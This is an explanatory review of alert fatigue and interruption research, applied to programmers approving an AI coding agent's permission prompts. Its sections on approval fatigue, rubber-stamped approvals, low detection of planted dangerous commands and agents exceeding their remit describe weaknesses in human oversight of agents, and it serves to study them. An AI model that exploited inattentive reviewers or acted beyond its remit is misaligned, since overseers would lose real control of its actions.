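# Alert fatigue and interruption costs when AI systems ask for human attention

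## Alerts, interruptions and escalations: what is counted and measured

Alert fatigue is a decline in how carefully or how often people respond to alerts when there are many of them or most are unhelpful. Interruption costs are the time, mistakes and strain that come from suspending one task to deal with another. People in hospitals, cockpits and control rooms have struggled with these problems for decades. The problems now matter for AI too, because software doing long tasks often stops partway to ask someone for permission, information or a decision.

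A programmer might be writing a design document while Claude Code, a coding tool made by the AI company Anthropic, fixes a bug in another window. In manual mode, the tool shows a box when it needs to run the project's tests. In the example in Anthropic's documentation, the box contains a short description ("Run the test suite"), the command and a question about whether to proceed. The programmer can say yes, say yes and stop further questions about similar commands, hand such decisions to an automated check, or refuse. They stop writing mid-sentence, read the box, choose yes and return to the document.

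When an AI agent keeps asking a programmer to approve commands, it interrupts the document the programmer is writing. The programmer has to find their place again, may have lost the second half of an argument, and ends the day more tired. The approvals can also become less careful. By the thirtieth request, the programmer may choose yes without reading the command, a habit that Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes as approval fatigue. Reducing one of these problems can worsen the other. Someone who approves everything in half a second barely loses their place, while someone who studies every command protects the project but disrupts their writing more. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) treats human attention as a finite resource, so questions about routine actions use up attention that will be needed later to review a dangerous one.

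### The terms

An alert is a signal from a system that something may need a person's attention. An alert does not have to interrupt anyone. For example, a user can check a small red dot on an icon later. *Qualitative Study of Inpatient Hospital Medicine Interruptive Alerts and Clinical Decision Support* uses the phrase "interruptive alerts" only for pop-ups in health records that require the user to act or acknowledge them.

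An interruption is an event that makes a person suspend one task to attend to another. In *Interruption science as a research field*, Stangl and Riedl (2023) use a narrower definition, taken from an earlier analysis of 247 publications, that also requires the suspension to be unexpected. This definition fits AI agents awkwardly, because people who set an agent to work know that it will probably ask them something, though not when, and they still have to suspend what they are doing. *Examining the cognitive processes underlying resumption costs in task-interruption contexts* distinguishes interruptions from distractions, such as a loud conversation, which people only have to ignore. An interruption requires them to form an intention to return, remember where the work stood and do something else in between.

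An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a task in several steps by using tools such as software commands or web searches, though definitions vary slightly. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) requires only that the system have tools that let it take actions. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) also requires the system to work in a loop, in which it plans, acts, observes the outcome and repeats. Agents ask for human attention so often because each pass through the loop gives them another chance to stop and ask.

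An escalation is a request from an automated system for a person to decide, approve or supply something. *Agent-Native Applications* (2026) gives two reasons to escalate, which are that the action may be high-stakes or irreversible, or that the instructions may be so ambiguous that the agent could spend a lot of effort on the wrong thing. High-stakes or irreversible actions typically lead to an approval request, in which the agent asks a person to allow or refuse a proposed action. Ambiguous instructions lead to a clarification question, in which the agent asks for information it lacks. Anthropic makes the same distinction in its guide for developers, with examples such as asking permission to delete files and asking a multiple-choice question about which database to use.

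Many of an agent's requests for human attention are for clarification. In a sample of 500,000 completed stretches of work in Claude Code, Anthropic found that the agent most often stopped to offer the user a choice between approaches (35%). Vague or incomplete requests accounted for 13%, missing passwords or access for 12%, and approval or confirmation before an action for 11%. Claude itself classified the reasons. The 11% figure probably leaves out most permission prompts, because they pause a stretch of work without ending it.

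Approval requests are common. Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, found them in 15 of the 21 commercial and open-source agent systems they examined in April 2026. Some products have since reduced them. In August 2026, Anthropic announced that an automated check would replace most approval requests by default on its individual and team plans (*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, 2026).

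### How an escalation differs from a hospital alarm

Much of the older evidence comes from hospitals. PSNet's *Alert Fatigue* (2019), a primer from a US government patient-safety site, reports that monitors in one set of intensive care units produced 187 warnings per patient per day. A heart monitor signals a condition that continues whether or not a nurse comes, whereas an escalation usually stops the agent's work until someone answers. Anthropic tells developers that Claude Code can stay paused indefinitely. A programmer who finishes writing a paragraph before answering protects the document but leaves the agent idle. Ignoring an approval request mostly wastes time, whereas ignoring an alarm can harm a patient. The danger with approval requests is that people may approve them carelessly to get the idle agent working again.

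The requests also differ in content. A nurse has to check a fact, such as whether the pulse is really that low, and then act on it, while a programmer has to judge a proposal. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 about how they make such decisions. Their decisions depended on the action's scope and risk, whether it fitted the task, their familiarity with the agent, and the environment in which it was running. Little of this appears in the text of a command. Wang and colleagues give the example of deleting all temporary files in a project folder, which may be useful cleanup or a disaster depending on how the project works. To answer well, the programmer has to recall that context, which pushes the document further out of mind.

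Medication warnings fall somewhere in between. When a physician enters a prescription, a pop-up warns that the dose is high or that two drugs interact. The software is responding to a person's decision, whereas an approval request has a person respond to an action the software proposes. In both cases the easiest response lets the action go ahead, which is the main reason to think that findings about dismissed warnings are relevant to approvals. The comparison is limited because physicians who dismiss a warning are standing by a prescription they have already thought about, while a programmer who approves a command is vouching for something that another person or a system wrote.

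### The measures

Researchers use seven main measures, and each has a characteristic weakness.

| Measure | What it captures | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Completion time | How long the interrupted task takes, ideally without the interruption itself | Extra effort that keeps the time down |
| Resumption lag | Time from the end of the interruption to the first action back on the original task | Trouble that surfaces later in the task |
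| Error rate | Wrong, repeated or omitted steps | Strain behind error-free work |
| Reported workload | People's own ratings of effort, time pressure and frustration | Effects that people do not notice |
| Override rate | Share of alerts that people dismiss without doing what the alert advises | Whether the alerts deserved dismissal |
| Response time | Time between the appearance of an alert or request and the answer | The difference between expertise and haste |
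| Detection rate | Share of real problems put before a reviewer that the reviewer catches | Harmless actions that the reviewer also blocks |

In the programmer's case, completion time, resumption lag, error rate and reported workload mostly measure work on the document, while the other measures concern the answer. "Override" can mean a doctor dismissing a warning, but people who write about AI oversight sometimes use it for a reviewer overruling the software, which is nearly the reverse.

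Measuring only time and quality can make interruptions look beneficial. In *The Cost of Interrupted Work*, Mark, Gudith and Klocke found that people completed interrupted tasks in less time than uninterrupted ones, with no difference in quality. But the participants also reported more stress, frustration, time pressure and effort, and the researchers concluded that people had worked faster to make up for the interruptions. Researchers usually collect such reports with the NASA Task Load Index, a workload questionnaire. In *Development of NASA-TLX (Task Load Index)*, Hart and Staveland based it on ratings of 10 workload-related factors from 16 experiments, which ranged from simple mental tasks to aircraft simulations.

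Resumption lag is the time between the end of an interruption and the person's return to the task. It excludes the time a programmer spends reading a dialog box, for example, so an estimate of the total time lost to the interruption has to add that reading time.

Response time is easy to collect but hard to interpret. One study of computer reminders for doctors, which *Workload and workflow implications* summarises, assumed that doctors had ignored any reminder they closed within three seconds. That seems reasonable for a paragraph of clinical advice, but it would be a poor rule for a programmer who can recognise a familiar test command at a glance. Trends are probably more informative than thresholds. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) proposes watching for review times that fall while the approval rate stays constant, or that fail to rise as the agent's operations become more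 complex.

### Why an approval rate cannot show good judgement

Approval and override rates are the easiest figures to extract from a log, so they turn up everywhere. Some arithmetic shows how little they establish. Let *b* be the base rate, meaning the share of requests that are actually harmful. Let *d* be the detection rate, and let *f* be the share of harmless requests that the reviewer refuses anyway. Then:

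approval rate = 1 − [*b* × *d* + (1 − *b*) × *f*]

Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests, of which 30 are harmful. A perfect reviewer refuses those 30 and approves 97% of requests. A reviewer who refuses 30 requests at random also approves 97%, but on average catches only about one harmful request, a detection rate of 3%. Approval rates are an even worse measure of detection when harmful requests are rarer. If only one request in 1,000 is harmful, the approval rate is 99.9% for a perfect reviewer and 100% for one who approves everything.

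Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts. That rate alone doesn't show whether users review the prompts carefully. A separate test suggests inattention, because paid testers refused only 13.6% of the dangerous commands that experimenters had planted among ordinary prompts.

The same reasoning applies to hospital warnings, with the positive predictive value (the share of alerts that point to a real problem) in place of the base rate. If one alert in ten is right, a flawless doctor overrides 90% of them. Poly, Islam and colleagues (2020), in *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, reviewed 23 studies and found average override rates between 46% and 96%. The share of overrides that expert reviewers judged appropriate ranged from 29% to 100%. In one study, clinicians overrode 93% of warnings about doses, and reviewers considered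 88.8% of those overrides appropriate. In another, doctors overrode 78.2% of warnings about prescribing for patients with poor kidney function, and only 29.4% of those overrides were appropriate. The second group had the lower override rate but made roughly 55 inappropriate overrides per 100 alerts, compared with 10 in the first.

Even measuring whether responses were appropriate doesn't show whether people paid attention. A doctor who dismissed every alert unread would score well if most alerts were spurious. Similarly, Salerno and colleagues advise designers of permission systems not to treat repeated approvals as a stable preference, since they may reflect fatigue. A tool that learned from a tired programmer's clicks which questions to stop asking would treat approvals given without attention as permission to act without asking in future.

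Detection rate is the closest measure of judgement, but it requires cases with a known right answer. Reid and colleagues suggest either planting known failures among the real requests, or having people review past cases again with ample time and comparing the results with what reviewers catch under their normal load.

The detection rate still depends heavily on the test. In one arm of the experiment in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), participants answered a prompt for each action and approved 40.3% of the actions that exceeded the agent's remit. They therefore caught about 60%, over four times the rate among Anthropic's testers. But seven of the 18 actions in that simulated working day exceeded the remit, whereas Anthropic planted a single dangerous command in each session, so the gap does not show that one group was more careful.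 Reports of a detection rate should also give the share of harmless actions refused, because a reviewer who refuses every action will have a perfect detection rate.

### Two research traditions

The measures come from fields that developed largely separately. Alarm research began in workplaces where machines monitor for problems. *Temporal Change in Alert Override Rate* traces the idea of alert fatigue to "alarm fatigue", which researchers observed in aviation and nuclear work, where false alarms were frequent. In refineries and chemical plants, one fault could also set off a flood of alarms, and engineers developed alarm management in response. Medicine took up the subject later, and PSNet notes that people rarely discussed alert fatigue before electronic health records became widespread. Studies in this tradition typically use logs of alarms and responses, which seldom record what the nurse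 or operator was doing when the alarm sounded.

Stangl and Riedl trace interruption research to psychology experiments by Kurt Lewin and his students in the 1920s. Two of those students were Bluma Zeigarnik, who found that people recalled interrupted tasks more often than uninterrupted ones, and Maria Ovsiankina, who found that people tend to return to unfinished actions. Researchers in computing and management took up the topic as email, messaging and smartphones made interruptions more common in office work. Their experiments usually measure performance on the interrupted task, and the interrupting task is often filler whose answer has no consequences. Many of these experiments are based on the memory for goals theory, which holds that people keep information about a suspended task in memory during an interruption and have to retrieve it before they can resume.

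## How an interruption slows a task and causes errors

Suppose the programmer is halfway through a sentence about why the team should keep its old database when a permission box appears. They notice the box, stop writing, read the command, answer, and return to the document. Trafton, Altmann and colleagues (2003) used this kind of timeline to analyse interruptions in *Preparing to resume an interrupted task*. It begins with an alert, such as a ringing phone. The interruption lag is the time between the alert and the start of the interrupting task, when a person can still make a mental note of where they are. The resumption lag is the time between the end of the interrupting task and the first action back on the original task.

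The programmer has to remember their sentence throughout this sequence. If the memory fades, they may need a few seconds to recover it, or may carry on from the wrong place without noticing.

### The memory-for-goals model

The most widely used account of what happens to the sentence comes from *Memory for goals* (Altmann and Trafton, 2002). A goal here is a mental representation of an intention, such as finishing the point about the database. Altmann and Trafton argued that goals are ordinary memories, which fade and get mixed up with one another. Many earlier theories assumed instead that people keep goals in a "stack", with the newest on top, so that completing one automatically uncovers the one before. On that view, answering the permission box would bring the sentence straight back. Altmann and Trafton built a computer simulation of their own account and compared its results with people's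 times and errors on the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which players often have to set aside the move they want while they clear smaller disks out of the way.

In the model, a person who asks "what was I doing?" gets back whichever goal is most active at that instant. Activation depends on how often and how recently the person has used the goal:

activation = ln(*n* / √*T*)

Here *n* is the number of times the person has brought the goal to mind, and *T* is the time since they formed it. The goal competes with other goals, old and new, that have not yet faded. Activation fluctuates at random, so the person sometimes recalls a slightly weaker goal instead of the strongest one.

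The formula predicts that longer interruptions make a goal harder to recover, but that each added second has less effect than the one before. While the programmer reads the command, *n* stays the same and *T* grows. Each doubling of *T* lowers activation by about 0.35. If the programmer formed the goal five seconds before the box appeared, the first ten seconds of reading lower its activation by 0.55, and the next ten lower it by another 0.26.

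It also predicts that a brief warning helps, because people can use it to raise *n*. Altmann and Trafton assume that someone concentrating on a goal can bring it to mind about ten times a second, so half a second of concentration gives an *n* of 5 and two seconds gives an *n* of 20. After 30 seconds of other work, activation would be about −0.1 with half a second of preparation and 1.3 with two seconds. Preparing for much longer can make the goal so strong that it intrudes on whatever the person does next.

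In the model, the programmer needs a cue as well as preparation to resume the sentence. When they return, the goal of answering the box is newer than the goal of finishing the sentence and has had less time to fade. The older goal needs a boost from a cue, which is anything the person sees or thinks of that they associate with that goal. The programmer must have noticed the cue before leaving, it must still be there when they return, and it should not remind them of too many other things. A cursor at the end of a half-written sentence meets these conditions well, unless the agent has opened another window on top of it.

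Trafton and colleagues say that this simplified formula works reasonably well for up to a few tens of seconds, but that a fuller equation, which counts the age of each retrieval separately, may be better for longer periods. The shorter range covers a quick approval but not a ten-minute review of an agent's code.

### How long people take to resume

Trafton and colleagues tested the prediction about warnings on 17 employees of the US Naval Research Laboratory, who planned tank missions on a computer. In each of three 20-minute sessions, the software interrupted them ten times with a different task, which was to classify approaching objects, such as aircraft, as hostile or neutral for about 30 seconds. Eight participants got an eight-second warning, during which the mouse and keyboard froze, and the other nine got no warning. Before the tank task came back, the software moved the cursor to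 a corner and deactivated every window, so nobody could use the cursor or an active window to mark their place.

Participants spoke their thoughts aloud. Those with a warning prepared for an average of 13.5 of their 30 interruptions without being told to, compared with 3.1 for those without a warning. Of the preparatory remarks, 62% were about what to do next rather than what the participant had just been doing, and 79% referred to something visible on the screen. This fits the model's emphasis on cues, but the experiment did not test the role of cues because it did not vary them.

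In the first session, the warning saved participants about four seconds when they returned to the task, less than the eight seconds they spent waiting. By the second session the difference was no longer significant, because the participants without a warning had become faster with practice. With groups of eight and nine people, the experiment could easily have missed a smaller benefit. The researchers suggested that a warning of one or two seconds would work equally well, but they did not test this. In pilot tests, a countdown timer seemed to hold people's attention and keep them from preparing.

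An AI agent that waits for an answer lets the programmer choose the length of the interruption lag. They could take two seconds to memorize the rest of their sentence before answering, or finish the sentence and answer at a breakpoint. The participants in this experiment could not finish their sentence first because their keyboards had frozen.

Monk, Trafton and Boehm-Davis (2008), in *The Effect of Interruption Duration and Demand on Resuming Suspended Goals*, examined much shorter delays. Students programmed a simulated video recorder by clicking buttons. Every few seconds the recorder disappeared and they had to follow a moving aeroplane symbol with the mouse. In the first experiment, 12 students had interruptions of 3, 8 or 13 seconds. They took 1.55 seconds on average to make their first click after an interruption, compared with 0.95 seconds between clicks in uninterrupted trials, and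 they took longer after longer interruptions.

The second experiment, with another 12 students, extended the interruptions to 58 seconds. On the researchers' fitted curve, the resumption lag rises from about 1.2 seconds after a 3-second interruption to 1.8 seconds after a 58-second one, and half of that increase comes by 13 seconds. The model predicts a curve of this shape. The researchers also considered whether people keep both tasks ready during short interruptions but not during longer ones. They argued that this would produce a sudden step in the curve, and they saw a smooth rise. But the curve rests on six averages from the 11 students with usable data, so it is only modest evidence for one explanation over the other.

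The flattening of the curve may explain why earlier researchers found no effect of interruption length. Gillie and Broadbent (1989) found that neither 30-second interruptions nor interruptions of two and three-quarter minutes harmed performance on a computer game. Monk and colleagues pointed out that most of the fading would have happened within the first 30 seconds, and that overall performance is an imprecise measure of what happens when people return to a task. Hodgetts and Jones (2006), working separately, found that people returned more slowly to a puzzle similar to the Tower of Hanoi after 18-second interruptions than after 6-second ones.

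In Monk and colleagues' third experiment, 36 students were each interrupted by one of three tasks. Those who looked at a blank screen took 1.32 seconds to resume, those who tracked an aeroplane took 1.61 seconds, and those who compared each spoken letter with the previous one took 1.79 seconds. Each additional second of interruption added 39 milliseconds to the resumption lag after the letter task but only 11 after the blank screen, probably because comparing letters left students no spare attention for rehearsing their next click. The exact rates are uncertain, because the tracking task added 13 milliseconds per second in this experiment but more than 30 in both earlier ones.

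For the programmer, recognising a familiar test command is probably closer to the tracking task, and working out whether a folder is safe to delete is probably closer to the letter task. If so, the approvals that deserve the most thought also do the most harm to the programmer's work on the document.

At 0.6 seconds each, 30 interruptions would delay someone by only 18 seconds a day. But the students only had to remember which button to press next. The screen showed the state of the recorder, and the cursor was back where they had left it. Planning a tank mission was harder, and in that task a warning alone made a difference of four seconds. Writing an argument is probably more like planning a mission than like setting a video recorder.

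### Returning to the wrong place

People who return to a task quickly after an interruption may still make mistakes. In *Momentary Interruptions Can Derail the Train of Thought* (Altmann, Trafton and Hambrick, 2014), 300 students repeated a cycle of seven steps whose order spelled the word UNRAVEL. Nothing on the screen showed which step came next. Each step was a choice about letters and digits on the screen. For U, the students reported whether a character was underlined or italic, and for R, whether one was red or yellow. Each step had its own pair of answer keys, so the researchers could tell whether a student had chosen the wrong step or answered the right one incorrectly.

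About every six steps, the students had to copy a few characters into a box. Copying four characters took 4.4 seconds on average, and immediately afterwards the students went to the wrong step 5.8% of the time, compared with 1.8% at other times. That is roughly one additional error for every 25 interruptions. Copying two characters took 2.8 seconds, and the rates were 4.3% and 2.0%. Interruptions did not affect how often students gave a wrong answer when they were on the right step, so they seem to have made students lose their place without disturbing their general concentration.

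The students barely slowed down. They took 3.04 seconds over the next step after the longer interruptions, instead of 2.73, and showed no measurable delay after the shorter ones. Someone who measured only this delay would have wrongly concluded that the 2.8-second interruptions were harmless. Altmann and colleagues suggested that earlier experiments found delays instead of errors because their screens showed more information, which people could take time to use to work out where they had left off.

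Fading over time, as described in the original model, could not fully explain these errors, because a 2.8-second interruption lasted no longer than an ordinary step. Altmann and colleagues proposed that attending to one step normally primes the next, and that even a brief interruption disrupts this priming. The error rates themselves may not carry over to other settings, partly because the researchers asked students to go faster whenever they scored above 90%.

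Researchers disagree about how long the disruption lasts. In the UNRAVEL task, performance suffered only on the first step after an interruption. Monk (2004), in *The Residual Disruption Effect in Interrupted Task Performance*, found that people's performance was still worse after they had resumed. The evidence on the quality of the finished work is also mixed. The Association for Psychological Science's *Even Small Distractions Derail Productivity* reports research at George Mason University in which interruptions lowered quality as well as speed. But in the experiment in *The effect of interruption on the decision-making process*, an interruption had no overall effect on the quality of people's choices, apparently because they remembered enough of what they had already read.

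Such errors can be far more serious outside the laboratory. Monk and colleagues note that US accident investigators have attributed plane crashes partly to interruptions of pilots' preflight checklists. In hospitals, researchers have watched nurses give medication and recorded both the interruptions and the mistakes.

Observation alone cannot show that interruptions on a ward cause errors, even if interrupted nurses make more mistakes, because the interruptions are not randomly assigned. A complicated prescription is easier to get wrong, and it also keeps the nurse at the medicine trolley longer, giving colleagues more opportunity to interrupt. Short staffing could also increase both interruptions and errors. Sometimes a colleague may interrupt because something is already going wrong. Researchers can statistically adjust for such differences only if they measured them. The UNRAVEL experiment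 makes a causal link more believable because the researchers controlled when the interruptions came, but it cannot show how many errors a hospital would prevent by stopping them.

### Attention residue

An interruption can harm work on the interrupting task as well as the original one, because people may still be thinking about the task they left. Sophie Leroy, now at the University of Washington Bothell, called this "attention residue" in *Why is it so hard to do my work?* (2009).

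*The surprising benefits of time pressure at work* (Jarrett, 2009) describes the two experiments. In the first, 84 undergraduates worked on a word puzzle before assessing job applicants' CVs. Leroy gave some a puzzle they could finish and others an impossible one. She put half the students under time pressure by telling them other people had struggled to finish in the five minutes available. Between the two tasks, the students judged whether strings of letters were real words. Unusually fast recognition of words from the puzzle suggested that they were still thinking about it.

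Students who had finished the puzzle under time pressure showed less residue than the others. In the second experiment, with 78 undergraduates, they were also better at assessing the CVs. Students who had finished without time pressure did not get the same benefit. Leroy's explanation was that finishing a task under time pressure gives people a sense of closure, and the students who had done so were indeed the most confident that they had finished.

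These students were moving on to a new task and did not have to return to the old one. In *Tasks Interrupted* (2018), Leroy and Glomb studied something closer to a real interruption by having participants leave a task unfinished and return to it later. According to University of Washington Bothell's *An ongoing study on the success of staying focused* (2024), participants who expected to be short of time when they returned processed information less carefully during the interrupting task, missed errors in it and were less likely to choose the best option. Those who expected to have plenty of time did better. Time pressure therefore made it easier for people to stop thinking about a task they had completed, but harder to stop thinking about an unfinished one. Leroy and Glomb also found that a short plan for resuming the task reduced the problem.

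Leroy was an author of both this study and a 2016 paper with Schmidt on attention residue after interruptions, listed in Leroy's *Academic CV* (2026). The two papers extend the original finding but are not independent replications of it.

Attention residue is compatible with the memory-for-goals model. Suspended goals fade in that model, but they can also remain active enough to interfere, especially when people have rehearsed them. A programmer who keeps repeating the unfinished sentence will return to it more easily but may read the agent's command less carefully while interrupted. If the document were due that afternoon, the programmer would be in much the same position as Leroy and Glomb's hurried participants, who missed errors in the interrupting task. Applying these findings to the programmer is only a plausible extension, because nobody in the experiments was reviewing an AI agent's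 actions.

### The 23-minute claim

Articles about productivity often misreport a figure of about 23 minutes, measured by Gloria Mark, a researcher at the University of California, Irvine, as the time people need to recover from an interruption. For example, *Brain-Based Tips For Sharpening Your Focus*, a Forbes article excerpted by the university, states that it takes over 23 minutes "to fully regain focus".

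In a Gallup interview, *Too Many Interruptions at Work?*, Mark described a study in which her team followed 36 managers, analysts, engineers and other office workers for three days and timed everything they did. When people left a piece of work because of an interruption, they returned to it the same day in 81.9% of cases, after an average of 23 minutes and 15 seconds. In between, they typically worked on about two other tasks.

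Other versions of the number exist. Poynter, for example, quotes an article about Mark's research that gave 25 minutes. *No Task Left Behind?* (Mark, Gonzalez and Harris, 2005) reports closely related observations, but of 24 workers, so the interview is the safer source for the exact figure. Some journalists have kept the original meaning. A 2016 Quartz article, *Neuroscientists say multitasking literally drains the energy reserves of your brain*, mentions the two intervening tasks and gives 23 minutes as the time people take to return to their work.

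Unlike a resumption lag, Mark's figure includes time people spent on other things, some of which may have been more urgent than the work they had left. It stops when they return to the original work, so it doesn't measure how long they then took to concentrate. The average leaves out work that people did not resume that day. People had interrupted themselves in about 44% of cases.

The popular version is also hard to reconcile with the rest of Mark's data. The same workers switched between projects every ten and a half minutes on average, so they would hardly ever have been focused if regaining focus took 23 minutes. At 23 minutes each, the programmer's 30 approval requests would take up more than 11 hours a day.

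Mark's figure does describe a real risk, because people who stop working on something often do not go straight back. A programmer who takes five seconds to approve a command and then answers two emails while the agent runs could easily be away from the document for 23 minutes.

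## How frequency, timing and task difficulty change the cost

If one approval request costs the programmer 20 seconds, the obvious guess is that ten requests cost 200. That guess follows from a simple total:

total cost = *N* × (*h* + *r*) + cost of errors

Here *N* is the number of interruptions, *h* is the handling time (reading and answering the request) and *r* is the resumption lag. If, for illustration, a programmer gets ten requests in an hour, and each takes 15 seconds to handle and 5 to resume from, the programmer loses 200 seconds. If one interruption in 25 also causes a mistake in the document, which is about the rate of extra errors in the UNRAVEL experiment, and each mistake takes two minutes to fix, that adds 48 seconds on average. The total is about four minutes, or 7% of the hour. A single request would take up about 25 seconds on average.

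This total treats every interruption as separate, so it leaves out the effect of how they are spaced. Ten evenly spaced requests cut the hour into 11 stretches of about five minutes. If the next part of the argument takes ten unbroken minutes to work out, and the programmer has to start again after each request, they will never finish it. With a single request halfway through the hour, they would have time for four such pieces of thinking. They would also have time for four if all ten requests came in the first 15 minutes, which is part of the case for delivering notifications in batches. The example exaggerates this effect, because people rarely have to restart from nothing.

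The total also assumes that *h* and *r* stay the same however many interruptions there are. In practice, people may hurry when requests pile up, or get better at resuming. For instance, the naval laboratory staff who were interrupted without warning while planning tank missions had become faster at resuming by their second session.

### Harder tasks and more interruptions

In *The Influence of Task Interruption on Individual Decision Making*, Speier, Valacich and Vessey (1999) varied task difficulty and the number of interruptions. They had 238 undergraduates solve production problems on a computer. In the simple problems, the students looked up figures or spotted trends in machine schedules. In the complex ones, they ranked six warehouse sites on five kinds of cost, or decided how much paint a factory should make and how many workers it needed. Occasionally a new screen appeared with a request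 for information from their manager, which they had to deal with before returning to the problem.

| Task | Interruptions per task | Average time on the task, excluding interruptions | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 0 or 4 | 110 or 91 seconds | No significant difference |
| Complex, first experiment | 0 or 4 | 608 or 761 seconds | Lower with interruptions |
| Complex, second experiment | 4 or 12 | 831 or 1,703 seconds | Lower with 12 |

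Interruptions made the simple work faster and the complex work slower. Speier and colleagues explained this with a theory of distraction in which interruptions raise arousal and narrow attention. Narrower attention does little harm to someone looking up a number and may even help, but someone comparing warehouses has to keep many facts in view, and some of the facts they drop will matter. The groups' average accuracy scores were close, so the times are the more striking result.

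For complex work, the later interruptions seem to have added more time than the early ones. Four interruptions added about 38 seconds each in the first experiment, and the eight extra interruptions in the second added about 109 seconds each. The comparison is rough because different students took part in each experiment, but a fixed resumption lag of a few seconds could not explain either figure. The students were probably rereading information.

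Students who were interrupted more often also answered the manager's questions faster and less accurately. Those with 12 interruptions spent an average of 21.3 seconds on each question, compared with 37.6 seconds for those with four. Speier and colleagues suggested that the students could no longer take in the questions or no longer cared about them, though they did not measure frustration. Students could also click OK without attempting an answer, so some may have skipped questions. A programmer who stops reading approval requests would also respond faster and less accurately.

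Other experiments found quite different effects of frequency. In Conard and Marsh's *Single And Multiple Interruptions Increase Task Performance Time*, 110 undergraduates assembled a jigsaw puzzle. Those who were not interrupted were 26% faster than those interrupted once and 30% faster than those interrupted several times. The two interrupted groups did not differ significantly, so most of the delay came with the first interruption.

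*Examining the Effect of Interruptions at Different Breakpoints and Frequencies*, a master's thesis by Powers (2019), compared one interruption with three. In the experiment, 54 students planned parts of a weekend trip to Chicago while pop-up messages appeared with offers that they had to read and close. The number of messages made no significant difference to errors, resumption lag or task time. But the task time excluded the reading time and the resumption lag, so three interruptions still took more of the students' time than one. The experiment found no significant effect beyond this added time, which is what the simple total predicts.

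The students also adapted to the messages. Those who received only two during the session spent 10.4 seconds on the first and 8.0 on the second. Those who received six spent less and less time on them, probably because they had learned that no message required any action. This made the later interruptions less disruptive, but a student who had learned to close messages quickly would also have been more likely to miss one that mattered.

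So ten interruptions might be more or less than ten times as disruptive as one. The disruption per interruption rose with the number of interruptions when students had to combine many facts to choose warehouse sites and answer a real question at each interruption. It did not rise when the interruption was a message to read and close, or when people could see from a half-finished puzzle where they had stopped. These differences may explain the results, but the three experiments differed in many other ways, and none tested enough different numbers of interruptions to draw a curve. A programmer who is writing an argument while judging unfamiliar commands has more in common with the students choosing warehouse sites than with the other participants.

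### Working faster at a price

In the experiment by Mark and colleagues that found people worked faster but with more stress when interrupted, 48 participants, mostly German university students, played a human resources manager answering a backlog of emails. In two of the three rounds, a "supervisor" telephoned or messaged them about every two minutes with a question. Participants took 22.8 minutes to finish the uninterrupted round and about 20.5 minutes to finish each interrupted one.

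Those times exclude the interruptions, so the participants may not have finished the whole round any sooner. They also wrote slightly less, at 29 or 30 words per email instead of 31.5, and their average stress rating rose from 6.9 to more than 9 on a 20-point scale.

Mark and colleagues did not measure speed just after each interruption, so they could not tell whether each one still caused a delay that people made up later. Each round lasted only about 20 minutes, so they also could not tell whether people would cope with a whole day of such interruptions. They measured quality by counting polite phrases, typing errors and misspelled names, which would have missed a badly judged reply. Their task, looking up facts for routine emails, was also closer to the simple problems in the production experiment than to the complex ones, which may explain why the two sets of results differ.

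The evidence conflicts on whether a question disrupts people less when it relates to what they are already working on. Mark and colleagues found that questions on the same topic as the emails took up as much time as questions about a company party. In the production experiment, students spent 40% longer on complex tasks when the manager's questions used different data from the task. The similar questions in that experiment used the same figures the students were working with, whereas those in Mark and colleagues' study shared only a topic with the emails. An agent's question about the design document might therefore disrupt the programmer less if the answer is already on the page, but a question that is only about the same project may be just as disruptive as an unrelated one.

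### Interrupting at a breakpoint

A breakpoint is a moment between two steps of a task, when a person has to hold little in memory. The idea comes from psychologists who asked people to watch films of everyday activities and mark where one action ended and the next began. Viewers largely agreed, and could mark either large or small units. *Oasis* (Iqbal and Bailey, 2010) gives examples for programmers. Going from editing code to compiling it is a fine breakpoint, going from one source file to another is medium, and leaving the code to use a media player is coarse.

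Adamczyk and Bailey (2004), in *If Not Now, When?*, tested whether some moments in a task are better for interruptions than others. Sixteen students edited documents, summarised news videos and searched the web for publications. An experimenter watched their screens remotely and sent full-screen news items at moments the researchers had predicted would be good, such as just after a correction, or bad, such as partway through one. Other items came at random times.

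Annoyance ratings were 56% higher at the bad moments than at the good ones, and frustration ratings were 49% higher. The moment of interruption had no significant effect on task time or resumption lag, although the software recorded events only to the nearest second and could have missed a small difference. Some of the annoyance came from the experiment's design, because at the bad moments in the video task the news item covered the film while the narrator was still talking. When Adamczyk and Bailey compared good moments with random ones, which is closer to the choice designers face, only the ratings of time pressure differed significantly.

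A larger experiment did find an effect on time. Bailey and Konstan (2006), in *On the need for attention-aware systems*, gave 50 people short tasks such as adding numbers or filling in a form. Half had to stop about midway through most tasks to read a news summary or decide what to do with some shares. The other half did the same extra work between tasks. Interruptions midway slowed people by 3% to 27%, depending on the task, while extra work between tasks did not slow them.

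How much an interruption slows people may depend more on what they have to keep in their heads than on how hard the task is. Bailey and Konstan concluded that interruptions tended to slow harder tasks more, but reading, which their participants ranked second hardest, slowed by only 7%. An interruption slowed people by 4.1 seconds when they had to count the matching words in a table of 40. It slowed them by 2.7 seconds when they had to tick the matching words in the same kind of table, where the ticks showed how far they had got. Adding four-digit numbers mentally slowed the most, by 7.6 seconds, and filling in a form slowed the least, by 1 second.

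People who were interrupted midway through tasks made about two errors in every ten tasks, twice as many as the others, and their error rate was just as high in tasks that weren't interrupted. Bailey and Konstan suggested that expecting an interruption uses up attention even when none comes. Haste is another possibility, since the same people finished the extra work about 15% faster, though that difference fell just short of statistical significance. Under either explanation, adding up the effects of individual interruptions would miss these errors, because they can't be traced to any particular interruption.

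Powers found that the kind of breakpoint matters too. Students took 3.2 seconds to resume when a message arrived at a coarse breakpoint, such as between writing down everything about one restaurant and looking up the next. They took 8.6 seconds at a fine breakpoint, such as between finding a ticket price and recording the total. Mental workload and frustration were also higher at fine breakpoints. The fine breakpoints also fell between two steps, but the students still had a number to remember, so it was not a good time to interrupt them.

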